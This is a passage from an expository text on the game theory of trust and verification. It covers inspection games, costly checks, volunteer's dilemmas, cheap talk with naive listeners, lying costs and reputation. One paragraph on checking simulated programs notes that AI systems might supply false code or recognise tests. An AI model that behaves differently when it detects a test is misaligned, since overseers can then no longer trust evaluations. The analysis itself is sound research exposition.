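| Above 20 | Alice walks away | 0% | 0 | 0 |

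The limit is 20 because the cheating rate reaches 20 percent at that cost. Blind trust then earns Alice an average of 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0, so the rate of good conduct has fallen to 80 percent, her threshold for trust.

Lowering the cost of checking reduces cheating but doesn't make Alice check more often. Alice checks just often enough to keep Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft, so her checking rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble's cheating rate has to keep Alice indifferent between checking and trusting, so it depends only on her payoffs, which include the cost of checking.

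Kovařík and colleagues prove a general principle behind this result. The value of a check is what a player would earn on average if she knew the other side's action before choosing, minus the most she can earn without knowing it. If she checks sometimes but not always, that value must equal the cost of the check, because she would always check if it were higher and never check if it were lower. Here, a check saves Alice 100 in 7 percent of cases, so it is worth 7. In the joint project, the mix of types fixed the value of a check, so a cheap check could be worth more than it cost. Here, the other side's conduct adjusts until the value equals the cost.

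### Adding honest, naive and defensive players

The calculation above treats every company as self-interested and every client as wise. It is easy to extend to other mixes.

If 75 percent of companies never cheat, Alice is still indifferent between checking and not checking only when the overall cheating rate is 7 percent. The self-interested quarter therefore cheat 28 percent of the time, and she still earns 16.25. She gains nothing from the honest majority because the other companies cheat more often. She gains from further honesty only when the self-interested make up less than 7 percent of companies. They then cheat every time, but they are so rare that she stops checking.

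Naive clients do no harm if they make up less than a sixth of all clients, because the wise ones check more often and keep the overall checking rate at 5/6. The naive also earn 16.25, since blind trust and checking have the same payoff. Once the naive exceed a sixth, cheating is profitable even if every wise client checks. Every self-interested company then cheats, and if there are no other companies, the wise clients walk away.

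Being defensive benefits clients, provided companies know about it. If theft costs them an extra 100, defensive clients will pay 7 for a check even when only 3.5 percent of companies cheat. In a market of such clients, companies cheat at that lower rate, and each client averages 17.1, more than wise clients would.

### Penalties and unreliable checks

An older literature studies the same structure as a contest between inspectors and possible offenders. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard version. A citizen gains g from an offence and loses a larger amount, p, if an inspector catches him. An inspection costs the inspector k and earns him r if it catches an offender. In equilibrium, citizens offend with probability k/r and inspectors inspect with probability g/p.

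The offence rate does not depend on the penalty p. If an offence gains a citizen 20 and the penalty is 100, inspectors check 20 percent of the time. If the penalty doubles, they check 10 percent of the time, and citizens offend as often as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the game to warn against treating a responsive opponent as a fixed risk, like the weather.

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that penalties do matter in populations of limited size. In their simulations, people copy others who earned more. When populations are very large, offending and inspecting cycle endlessly around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one kind of behaviour, and heavy penalties make it more likely that crime dies out. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also work well, and intermediate ones work worst. If inspectors are extremely rare, neither the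 penalty nor the gain affects the outcome. Crime then takes over if the initial share of offenders is below k/r and dies out if it is above.

These results depend on the strong assumption that people only imitate one another, so the offence cannot return once the last offender has reformed. If a few people always experimented, crime could return, and the standard result might partly hold again.

The reliability of checks matters more than the penalty. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out a general inspection game in which an inspection catches an offender only with probability λ. In Alice's case, this raises the cheating rate to c/(100λ) and the required checking rate to 5/(6λ). With λ = 0.9, Bobble cheats 7.8 percent of the time and Alice has to check 93 percent of the time. If λ is below 5/6, trust fails however little a check costs, because even if Alice always checks, a cheat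 escapes detection more than one time in six and earns more than 25 on average.

### When checks do not build trust

Even a perfect and cheap check does not guarantee trust. If Bobble always cheats, Alice learns nothing from a check, so she walks away without one. If she always walks away, Bobble has no reason to be honest. Kovařík and colleagues show that an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when checking is added, as long as the check costs at least as much as its information would be worth in that equilibrium. At a cost of 7, the equilibrium without trust survives if Bobble would cheat at least 72 percent of the time. They also prove that, under a mild condition on ties, a cheap enough check creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever a binding promise by the player being checked would make both better off than any equilibrium of the original game.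 The theory does not determine whether the players will choose this equilibrium.

In other games, checking does harm. In one example, a startup earns each of two partners 100. The second partner keeps her share in an account with a four-letter password. The first could try to steal it, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail, so he doesn't try. If he could cheaply simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would expect this and refuse to join, so both would lose their earnings from the startup.

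A check can also hurt the person who makes it. In another example, a player's partner has one action that is best for him whatever she does, and her best reply to it gives her a payoff of 2 and him 1. If he knows that she will check his choice before she makes hers, he can commit to a different action, and her best reply to that one gives her 1 and him 2.

The checks so far predict exactly what the other side will do. If a program makes random choices that nobody can predict, a check reveals only the odds. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make checking useless. In its example, Alice can lend 100 to Bob, whose robot either shares a profit of 40 equally or steals the money, and a check costs 2. Bob can submit a robot that is honest 99 percent of the time, and Alice will still lend after checking.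 Because she has already spent the 2 by then, he can lower the rate to 83.3 percent, where lending only just breaks even. But then she cannot recover the cost of the check, so she never checks, and trust collapses as it would if checks did not exist.

The paper proves that such checks cannot help in any game where the robot sees what Alice has done before it acts. They can help if she can trust by degrees and the robot cannot tell how far she has trusted it. Suppose she can also lend under safeguards that reduce each side's profit to 10 and the loss from a theft to 25. Bob no longer gains by lowering the robot's honesty to 83.3 percent, because below about 88 percent Alice would switch to the safer loan and he would earn less. In the solution to this example, Bob submits the 88 percent robot 92 percent of the time and a robot that always steals 8 percent of the time. Alice checks 31 percent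 of the time and otherwise makes the safer loan. On average, she earns about 3.4 and he earns about 17.2.

Learning only the odds is sometimes an advantage. In the startup example, a check that revealed only that the second partner picks her password at random would leave her money safe.

All these results assume that Alice checks the same program she later deals with and that the program cannot recognise a test. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other side might supply false source code or change it afterwards, and that more capable AI systems may be better at telling tests from reality. Human partners usually know when someone is checking them, and may also resent being checked.

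### Committing to a rule in advance

Alice does badly against Bob's robot because she cannot commit to a checking policy. If she could commit to checking every time and rejecting any robot that ever steals, Bob's best response would be a fully honest robot, and she would earn 18. Commitment would also help her in the game with Bobble. If she could commit to a checking rate slightly above 5/6, Bobble would never cheat, and she would earn about 25 − 7 × 5/6 = 19.2 instead of 16.25. She would also keep trusting Bobble until a check cost 30. But once Bobble was always honest, each check would waste 7, and she would be tempted to skip it. She therefore needs a commitment that she cannot quietly abandon, such as a contract with an outside auditor.

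Lenders face a similar problem. Suppose a lender advances 16 to a venture that will return any amount between 0 and 100 with equal likelihood, and only the borrower sees the result. An audit costs the lender 10. The contract requires the borrower either to repay 20 or to report having less and submit to an audit, after which the lender takes everything. Borrowers with more than 20 gain nothing by lying, so only the 20 percent who have less are audited. Audits then cost 2 per loan on average, and the lender breaks even. But because every borrower who reports having less than 20 is telling the truth, the lender would prefer to skip the audit and take whatever the borrower offers. If borrowers expected that, they would all report having less than 20.

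*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a manager who has to pick one of several options and can inspect any of them at a cost. An adviser already knows what each option is worth to her, but he has his own preferences and may lie. The manager commits in advance to which options she will inspect after each possible report from him.

Suppose a decision maker has 100 options, each with a 1 percent chance of being worth 100 to her and otherwise worth nothing, and each inspection costs her 2. She would lose by searching alone, because an inspection yields only 1 on average. Instead, she can ask an adviser to propose one option, inspect it, and accept it only if it is worth 100. Because the adviser gains only if she accepts, he proposes a valuable option whenever there is one, which happens 63 percent of the time. She earns about 61 on average, although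 she knows nothing about his preferences.

This rule fails when inspections cost more than they are worth. The manager should then take the option with the best average value. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that the manager can fall far short of the best possible rule either by inspecting options without the adviser or by asking the adviser for one proposal and inspecting it. But if advice is free, the better of the two always yields at least a third of what the best rule would, whatever the adviser wants, and at least half if all inspections cost the same.

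### Relying on other people's checks

Often several people could check, and one check would protect them all. Each would prefer someone else to pay for it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, introduced the standard model of this situation. Suppose that a check costs c and is worth v to each of n people, and that everyone decides at the same time. A person who checks gets v − c. A person who does not gets v unless nobody else checks either. If each checks with probability p, the two are equal when (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/v. The probability that nobody checks is then

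(c/v)^(n/(n−1))

| People who could check (c/v = 0.2) | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches 20 percent. Each person's average payoff is v − c in every row, so nobody benefits from sharing the task among more people.

Experiments support only part of this. In Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but groups with no volunteer became rarer, when the theory predicts they should become more common. In Kopányi-Peuker (2018), *Yes, I'll do it*, 648 people played once in groups of between 3 and about 100, and each received 10 euros if anyone in their group volunteered. When volunteering cost 5 euros, 67 percent of the groups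 of three had a volunteer, close to the predicted 65 percent. At a cost of 8 euros, 41 percent did, compared with a predicted 28 percent. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the largest group at the 8-euro cost, 18 percent of people volunteered, when the theory predicts well under 1 percent.

Goeree and colleagues explain the difference by adding random variation to people's choices. In a large group, everybody benefits if just one person departs from the equilibrium and volunteers. Another explanation is that some people like doing the job. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to all but one member of each group and then let anyone give up $1 or $4 to help the unlucky one. Between 15 and 36 percent volunteered at the first possible moment, although waiting might have let someone else pay. The share was highest when helping cost $1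 and the experimenters named the donor publicly. Participants in these experiments know that a volunteer is needed and what volunteering costs, whereas a person who relies on colleagues to check a report may not realise that nobody has done so.

The standard model also treats the danger as fixed. Suppose instead that two clients like Alice deal with Bobble, who cheats both or neither, and that each client hears what the other's check finds. Bobble gains from cheating only when neither client checks, and is indifferent between cheating and honesty when this happens one time in six. Each client therefore checks 59 percent of the time. Her own check matters only in the 41 percent of cases when the other client does not check, so the cheating rate has to rise to 17 percent before she is willing to pay 7. With three or more clients, the rate is 20 percent, at which a client who has heard nothing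 no longer gains from trusting, so sharing the results of checks almost triples the rate of cheating.

A check can also fail to find anything. In Ginzburg (2025), *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, voters choose how much effort to put into establishing a fact, and those who succeed share it with everyone they are connected to, directly or indirectly. More connections give each voter more people to learn from, but also more reason to leave the work to them. Voters end up better informed with more connections if a search usually succeeds early or not at all, as when looking up how a politician voted. If success usually comes only after long effort, as when establishing whether a politician is corrupt, more connections leave them worse informed because everyone gives up too soon.

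### When cheaper checks reduce disclosure

The other side can also respond to cheaper checks by changing what it reveals. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models a sender that wants an audience to accept something. For example, the sender could be a firm whose product is good with probability π, which is less than one half. A customer loses 1 by buying a bad product or turning down a good one, so she buys if she thinks the product is at least as likely to be good as bad. The firm can commit to a public test of the product, which costs more the more it moves customers' beliefs, at a rate κ. Each customer sees the result and can then pay to learn the truth. Customers' costs of checking are spread evenly between 0 and 1/r, so a higher r means cheaper checks.

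After a good test result, a customer's check may reveal that the product is bad and lose the firm a sale. After a bad or missing result, a check may reveal that the product is good and win the firm a sale without spending on tests. If testing is cheap (κ below 2), the lost sales matter more. Once r exceeds (κ + 4)/3, cheaper checks lead the firm to run a more informative test, and its payoff falls. If testing is expensive (κ above 2), cheaper checks never lead to more disclosure. Once r exceeds 4 − κ, the firm reveals less and less as checks get cheaper, until it reveals nothing.

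Customers can lose from this. Suppose that π = 0.2 and κ = 2.5, and that r rises from 1.2 to 2.

| | Checks cost 0.42 on average | Checks cost 0.25 on average |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's public test | Shows that the product is bad 60% of the time, otherwise leaves an even chance | None |
| Customers who check | 24% | 40% |
| Customers who end up knowing the truth | 84% | 40% |
| Customer's average loss, including the cost of checks | 0.14 | 0.16 |
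| Firm's payoff | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Cheaper checking can lead customers to check more but know less, leaving both sides worse off. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that this happens whenever κ is between 2 and 4(1 − π) and r rises from a value between 4π and 4 − κ to 2, the level at which checking is cheapest in the model, or very near 2.

The firm can gain from cheaper checks elsewhere, but not always by much. With π = 0.3 and κ = 3, it begins to withdraw information when r passes 1 and reveals nothing once r exceeds about 1.91. Its payoff falls from 0.27 to 0.17 over most of that range and starts to recover only when r reaches about 1.86.

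These boundaries apply when all customers need the same degree of confidence before they buy. If the required confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, checks win the firm as many sales as they lose, so cheaper checks do not change what it reveals. For a family of distributions between these extremes, Lukyanov and Safaryan divide κ by a measure, between 0 and 1, of how strongly customers' requirements cluster around one half. If the firm runs a test, cheaper checks make it reveal less when this ratio is between about 0.22 and 2.28, and more outside that range.

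Their last extension lets customers share what they find. Wider sharing leads to fewer checks, as in the volunteer's dilemma, but at any given level of public information every kind of customer is better off on average, because the savings outweigh any extra mistakes. Sharing can even make customers better off while leaving them less well informed as a whole. The authors prove this, with the firm's response included, for a case with two customers, where the largest drop in the share of customers who end up knowing the truth is only from 62.5 to 62.1 percent.

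## Advice when some speakers are honest and some listeners are naive

Sometimes checking an adviser's claim isn't worthwhile, and the listener has only the adviser's words to go on. In the boiler example, a biased engineer always said "replace", but most advisers with an interest in the outcome are less crude. They want roughly what is good for the client plus something for themselves, and they choose how much to exaggerate.

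### Why biased advice is vague

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the standard model of this situation. A sender who knows the state x sends a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, and a receiver then chooses an action y. In the version most later work uses, the receiver wants y to equal x and the sender wants it to equal x + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each player's loss is the squared distance between y and that player's ideal action.

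Suppose an engineer knows how much a firm should spend on its plant. Every amount from 0 to 10 (in thousands of dollars) is equally likely, and she wants the firm to spend 1 more than it should, so b = 1. She cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the managers believed her, she would add 1 to it. If they learned to subtract 1, she would add 2, and so on.

A vaguer message avoids this problem. Suppose she says only "minor" or "major", and the managers take "minor" to mean a need below 3 and "major" to mean one above 3. They spend the middle of the range, which is 1.5 or 6.5. If the need is exactly 3, she wants the firm to spend 4, which is halfway between 1.5 and 6.5, so either word suits her equally well. She prefers "minor" if the need is lower and "major" if it is higher. She therefore has no reason to lie, and the managers interpret her correctly.

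Crawford and Sobel prove that when the two sides always want different actions, the sender in every equilibrium divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which one contains the state. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. In the engineer's case, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, where b is her bias, so N intervals fit into a range of length U only if 2N(N − 1)b < U. She can use at most two intervals with a bias of 1 and seven with a bias of 0.1. With a bias of 2.5 or more, her advice carries no information.

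When the engineer says "major", the average need is 6.5 and the firm spends 6.5, so on average her bias neither deceives the firm nor makes it overspend. It does make her advice less precise, which hurts both sides. The firm's average loss is 3.1 and hers is 4.1, whereas she would lose only 1 if she could commit to reporting exact figures truthfully. The firm would also do better to let her decide, since it would then overspend by 1 every time and lose only 1.

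### Exaggeration when some listeners are naive

Biased advisers exaggerate in practice, and some clients believe them. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) explains this by assuming that the receiver is naive with probability α and does whatever the message recommends. Otherwise the receiver is wise ("strategic" in the paper) and works out what the message implies, given the sender's incentives. The sender cannot tell which kind of receiver she faces.

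Suppose for now that there is no upper limit on the state or on what the engineer can claim. Wise managers expect her to add some amount k to the true figure, so on hearing m they spend m − k. Naive managers spend m. Her average payoff is

−(1 − α)(m − k − x − b)² − α(m − x − b)²

and it is greatest when

(1 − α)(m − k − x − b) + α(m − x − b) = 0

In equilibrium the wise managers' expectation is correct, so m = x + k. Substituting this gives −(1 − α)b + α(k − b) = 0, or k = b/α. Her rule is therefore

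m = x + b/α

With b = 1, the speaker adds 2 to the true figure if half the managers are naive and 4 if a quarter are. Wise managers subtract that amount and learn the true figure, which they could not have learned from any message if all managers were wise. Naive managers overspend by the amount she added.

She adds no more than 4 because of the naive managers. At 4, they spend 3 more than she would like, and wise managers spend 1 less. Adding slightly more would move the wise managers closer to her ideal and the naive ones further from it. There are three times as many wise managers, but the naive ones are three times as far from her ideal, so the two effects cancel. With fewer naive managers, each would have to overspend by more before the effects cancelled, so she would exaggerate more.

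The engineer's own loss in this equilibrium is b²(1/α − 1), which is b² when half the managers are naive and 3b² when a quarter are. If fewer than half are naive, she would therefore gain from a binding promise to tell the truth. The result is different for a sender who speaks to many people at once and cares only about their average response, as a stock analyst might. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that she gets exactly what she wants in every state, whatever α is. Each naive investor is wrong by b/α, and naive investors make up a share α of the audience, so they always move the average by b. If 5 percent of investors are naive, each of them is wrong by 20b.

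Kartik and colleagues apply this to "Chinese walls", the rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business. If all investors were wise, a biased bank would only make its own advice less informative, so it would want to remove the conflict of interest itself. A bank that can move the market by misleading naive investors may not want to. Compulsory separation would then protect naive investors without hurting wise ones, who can decode the reports anyway.

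Naive listeners cannot protect themselves by discounting advice mechanically. Suppose they always subtract 1 from whatever the engineer recommends. She then adds 1 to her recommendation, and they overspend by b/α as before. To do better, they would have to work out how she responds to the discount.

### When claims have an upper limit

A known upper limit on the state restricts how much a sender can exaggerate. If everyone knows that the plant cannot need more than 10, an engineer who finds a need of 9 cannot claim 13. Ottaviani and Squintani solve the model for states spread evenly between 0 and U, with naive receivers who treat any message above U as U. In their equilibrium, the sender adds b/α to low states, which reveals them exactly to wise receivers, and is vague about high states.

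If half the managers are naive, b = 1 and U = 10, wise managers can infer the exact need from her claim up to a need of 7.6, for which she claims 9.6. For any greater need she claims 10, so wise managers know only that the need is between 7.6 and 10, and they spend 8.8. If a quarter are naive, wise managers can infer the exact need only up to 6. If fewer than a quarter are naive, the needs above that range fall into two or more categories, with messages that are all close to U.

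This equilibrium exists only if b/U < α. Otherwise b/α would be at least U, and the engineer would need to claim 10 or more even for a plant that needs nothing. The full condition is stricter and requires the bias to be below about 28 percent of the range if half the receivers are naive, and below 12.5 percent if a quarter are.

| Share of naive managers | What the engineer's claim reveals | Amount she adds | Wise manager's loss | Naive manager's loss | Average manager's loss | Engineer's loss |
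|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above or below 3 | None | 3.1 | – | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 25% | Exact need up to 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | Exact need up to 7.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100% | Exact need up to 9 | 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

Suppose a campaign teaches half of the naive managers how engineers behave, so that the naive share falls from 50 to 25 percent. The loss falls from 3.5 to 0.5 for the managers it reaches, but everyone else does worse. The remaining naive managers now face an engineer who adds 4 instead of 2, and their loss more than triples. Managers who were wise from the start know less, because the exact range has shrunk. The average manager's loss rises from 1.8 to 3.3.

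Educating everyone brings the average loss back only to 3.1. Ottaviani and Squintani prove more generally that a receiver who is certainly naive does better than one who is certainly wise. Believing everything the engineer says amounts to letting her decide, which is better than relying on vague messages from her when her bias is modest. But at a bias of about 3.3 or more, the firm would do better to ignore her and always spend 5.

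Reducing the bias has no such side effect. If the bias b falls from 1 to 0.5 while half the managers are naive, the engineer adds 1 instead of 2, and the exact range extends from 7.6 to 8.8. The naive manager's loss falls from 3.5 to 0.9, and the wise manager's loss also falls. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore prefer cutting the links between experts and interest groups to warning the public about biased experts.

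Their warning about education depends on which equilibrium people play. They also prove that all the vague equilibria of the original model survive when α is small enough, in which case educating a few people would change nothing. But those equilibria require odd beliefs, because wise managers have to conclude that the need is higher when the engineer unexpectedly names a slightly lower figure than usual. The exaggerating equilibrium better fits the laboratory finding that people inflate their messages yet convey more information than fully strategic play would allow.

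### Adding honest senders

So far every sender has been ready to exaggerate. If some are honest, a wise receiver has to judge whether the sender is honest as well as how much to discount the message. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) includes both types. In this model, strategic senders exaggerate, wise receivers are sceptical, and messages cluster together. Wise receivers may also respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action.

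A simpler case than Chen's shows how this can happen. Suppose that a plant needs spending of 0 with probability 60 percent, 5 with probability 20 percent and 10 with probability 20 percent. Half of engineers are honest. The others want the firm to spend as much as possible and always say "10". Only honest engineers say "5", so wise managers who hear it spend 5. Only one in six claims of "10" comes from an honest engineer, and the average need behind these claims is 4.2. Wise managers who hear "10" therefore spend less than those who hear "5".

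Self-interested engineers would do better with wise managers by saying "5", but they say "10" because naive managers then spend 10. This is worthwhile as long as more than one manager in seven is naive. With no naive managers, about a tenth of the self-interested engineers would switch to "5", and managers would then respond to both claims in the same way. Naive managers thus make moderate claims more credible, because they give exaggerators a reason to make extreme claims instead.

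Chen also studies what happens as honest senders and naive receivers both become very rare. The equilibrium approaches the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model, and senders use only the highest messages. In the first example, the engineer would still tell managers only whether the need is above or below 3, but she would use two figures close to 10 to do so. This addresses a gap in the original model, where the choice of words is arbitrary and there is always another equilibrium in which nobody listens.

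Without naive receivers, the presence of honest senders cannot explain why advice misleads people on average. Kartik and colleagues compare their results with a model by Morgan and Stocken, in which stock analysts may be biased and all investors are wise. In that model, investors believe bad news because a biased analyst has no reason to give it. Biased analysts issue rosier reports than unbiased ones, but investors allow for this, so their reading of the reports is right on average.

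Uncertainty about the sender's type can also last indefinitely. In *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw 2023), a sender who wants receivers to act wrongly sends the messages that a good sender would send if the facts were different. Suppose experts' observations are right 90 percent of the time, and that an honest expert reports what he sees while a dishonest one reports the opposite. A long run of reports, 90 percent of them saying that a chemical is safe, is equally likely whether the expert is honest and the chemical safe or the expert is dishonest and the chemical dangerous. If safe and dangerous were equally likely at first, a listener who gave the expert a 70 percent chance of being honest will end up 70 percent sure that the chemical is safe, and one who gave him 40 percent will end up 40 percent sure. More reports will not bring either listener closer to the truth or settle their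 disagreement.

### Senders who dislike lying

An adviser may also limit her lies because lying is unpleasant, laborious or punishable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) assumes that no listener is naive and that the sender's cost of lying grows with the size of the lie. It finds that the sender exaggerates, reveals low states and is vague about high ones. Her exaggeration fools nobody, but she still bears the cost of it because listeners expect it. If she told the truth, they would discount her report and conclude that the state was lower than it is.

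An example by Kartik and colleagues, in which the state has no upper limit, shows the size of the waste. If the lying cost is k times the square of the lie, an engineer who finds a large need exaggerates it by almost b/k, the same formula as before with k in place of α. With b = 1 and k = 2, she adds about 0.5 and her lying cost is about 0.5. With k = 0.5, she adds about 2 and her lying cost is about 2. Lowering k raises her total lying cost because she exaggerates so much more. She tells the truth only in the lowest state, since nobody could mistake it for a lower one.

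Lying costs also weaken the case for letting the adviser decide. Without them, a decision maker should prefer to hand over the decision unless the adviser's bias is large. In Kartik's main example, if lying costs are not too small, keeping the decision and listening to the adviser can be better whatever the size of the bias.

These costs apply to false statements, which may not mislead anyone. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019), lying depends only on the accepted meaning of a message, while deception depends on how the audience interprets it. By adding 2, the engineer lies to every manager but deceives only the naive ones. An engineer who told the truth to managers expecting exaggeration would deceive them without lying.

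Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, ask whether to penalise lying or deception. Their sender reports in an imperfect language. An accountant, for example, may know what a business is worth and that the official rules produce a different figure. The accountant gains when investors' estimate of the business rises. A lying cost c penalises distance between the report and the official figure. A deception cost e penalises distance between what investors believe after the report and what the accountant knows.

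The table applies their formulas to a case where the accountant knows the true value exactly, and both the true value and the error in the official figure have a standard deviation of 1.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Investors' remaining uncertainty | Accountant's average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 28% | 0.81 |
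| 0.1 | 4 | 9.8 | Under 0.1% | 4.8 |

A higher lying cost ties the report to the official figure, errors included, so it reduces exaggeration but leaves investors knowing less. A higher deception cost makes the accountant correct for the errors, so investors learn more. It also increases exaggeration, because investors trust the reports more and react more strongly to them, which makes inflating them more tempting. Deception costs do not deter this inflation, since investors expect it and subtract it.

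As the lying cost approaches zero, investors learn everything the accountant knows, but the accountant's exaggeration and penalties grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel do not take this limit literally, and they note that a sender facing such penalties would rather say nothing. In their basic model, combining a very high deception cost with a moderate lying cost gives investors nearly full information with the smallest penalty, which is close to 1 in this example. Adding a penalty for statements that are both false and misleading can reduce the total penalty the accountant incurs to almost nothing.

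The advice to tolerate some lying assumes that all investors are wise. In the second row of the table, a naive investor would overestimate the business by 0.81 on average, compared with 0.5 if the law penalised only lies. Where many investors are naive, a regulator has more reason to punish statements for being false, even if wise investors then learn less.

### Misjudging the audience

To use the rule m = x + b/α, the sender has to know what share of listeners is naive. Wise listeners have to know her bias and what she believes about that share, but not the share itself. Kartik and colleagues point out that the receiver need not be naive, as long as the sender thinks the receiver might be. An engineer who wrongly believes that a quarter of managers are naive will add 4, and managers who know that she believes this will subtract 4 and learn the exact need.

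Even wise managers spend the wrong amount if they misjudge what share of managers the engineer thinks are naive. If she thinks a quarter are naive and adds 4, while wise managers assume she thinks half are and subtract 2, they overspend by 2. If she thinks half are naive and adds 2, while they assume she thinks a quarter are and subtract 4, they underspend by 2. If a quarter really are naive and she knows that the wise subtract only 2, she does best to add 2.5, so the wise overspend by 0.5.

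People might reach the equilibrium by trial and error rather than by calculation. If wise managers currently subtract k, the engineer's best response is to add b + (1 − α)k. Suppose all managers begin by believing her and a quarter of them never learn. She adds 1, the wise managers learn to subtract 1, and she then adds 1.75. After seven more adjustments she adds about 3.7, close to the equilibrium of 4. If only a tenth are naive, the equilibrium is 10, but after the same number of adjustments she adds only 6.1. The formula is least reliable when naive listeners are rare, which is also when it predicts the greatest exaggeration.

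An honest engineer suffers from other engineers' exaggeration. If managers expect her to add 4 to what she needs, they will treat her truthful report of 5 as a need of 1. To be understood, she would have to give up literal truth and say "9". Few people seem to make this adjustment. In an experiment by Ballyk (2025), *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, senders knew that they shared the decision maker's interests and that the decision maker was wary of them. Most communicated badly, and many spoke as though the decision maker were not wary at all. Their main mistake was not thinking through how the decision maker would respond, and prompting them to do so helped.

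## Reputation, and why honest experts act defensively

The engineers in the examples so far advise once and leave. Most experts hope for more work, and the next client will ask how they treated the last one. In game theory, a player's reputation is the belief that others form about its type from its record. Wanting a good reputation can make a self-interested player behave well, but it can also lead an honest expert to do work or give advice that she knows is wrong.

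### How a few honest players discipline the others

Suppose one partner plays the basic trust game 20 times, each time with a new first mover who knows how he treated the earlier ones. The payoffs are as before: 0.3 each without trust, 0.6 each if he honours it, and 1 for him and 0 for her if he exploits it. If everyone knows that the partner is self-interested, nobody trusts him. He would exploit trust in round 20, because there are no later rounds in which he could lose by it, so the first mover in that round won't trust him. Since she will refuse whatever he does in round 19, he would exploit trust then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

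In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the player's type overturns this kind of argument. Wolitzky's *Lecture 9* (2024) describes their example of a chain store facing a series of possible competitors. If there is even a small chance that the store is of a type that fights every newcomer whatever the cost, an ordinary store would fight too, so competitors stay out until the last few rounds.

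The same reasoning applies to trust. Suppose 10 percent of partners always honour trust and the rest are self-interested. In round 20 the first mover trusts only if she thinks her partner is at least 50 percent likely to be honest. In round 19 a self-interested partner who exploits trust gets 1 and then 0.3, or 1.3 in total. If he honours it and the last first mover then trusts him, he gets 0.6 and then 1, or 1.6. But if self-interested partners always honoured trust in round 19, the first mover would learn nothing from it, and if she was doubtful she would still refuse in round 20. In equilibrium they therefore honour trust just often enough that half of the partners who have done so are honest. If the chance that the partner is honest is μ, he honours trust in round 19 with probability 2μ, so the first mover trusts him if μ is at least 0.25. The same step gives a threshold of 0.125 in round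 18 and 0.0625 in round 17.

| Round | Chance that the partner is honest, if he has behaved well so far | Chance that the first mover trusts | Chance that a self-interested partner honours trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 17 | 10% | 100% | 78% |
| 18 | 12.5% | 57% | 43% |
| 19 | 25% | 57% | 33% |
| 20 | 50% | 57% | 0% |

From round 18 on, the partner's reputation is exactly at each first mover's threshold for trusting him. She trusts with probability 4/7, which leaves a self-interested partner indifferent between honoring and abusing her trust. A single refusal ends trust for good, because the threshold keeps rising and the partner has no chance to improve his reputation. This also hurts honest partners, whose chance of being trusted in all of the last three rounds is less than one in five. Even so, a self-interested partner earns an average of 11.5 over the 20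 rounds, compared with 6 if everyone knew he was self-interested.

The number of final rounds in which self-interested partners exploit trust depends on the share of honest partners, not on the length of the game. If 1 percent of partners are honest, the exploitation starts in the last seven rounds. If 0.1 percent are honest, it starts in the last ten, whether the game has 20 rounds or 1,000.

A similar result holds for relationships with no fixed end. Each time a player acts honestly when others thought it unlikely, they become more convinced that he is committed to honesty. If their belief starts at 1 percent and each surprise at least doubles it, he can surprise them at most six times. After that they expect honest conduct and respond to it, even if they never become sure of his type. Levine (2021) credits the 1982 papers with showing that, if the player is patient enough, the only equilibrium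 is one with lasting honesty. Levine also studies reputation traps, in which past events give two otherwise identical players different reasons to be honest.

Reputations of this kind need not last. If others see a player's actions only imperfectly, a player with an excellent record can cheat occasionally and let people blame bad luck. Wolitzky reports a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that such lapses eventually destroy the reputation. A reputation can survive if players' types occasionally change. If customers remember only recent conduct, trust may rise and fall in cycles, as the player exploits them whenever his record is clean and then slowly regains their confidence.

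These arguments also assume that good conduct looks good. In many professions, the honest choice sometimes looks the same as the dishonest one.

### The mechanic nobody hires

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which an expert's concern for his reputation destroys all the gains from trade. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the main steps of the argument.

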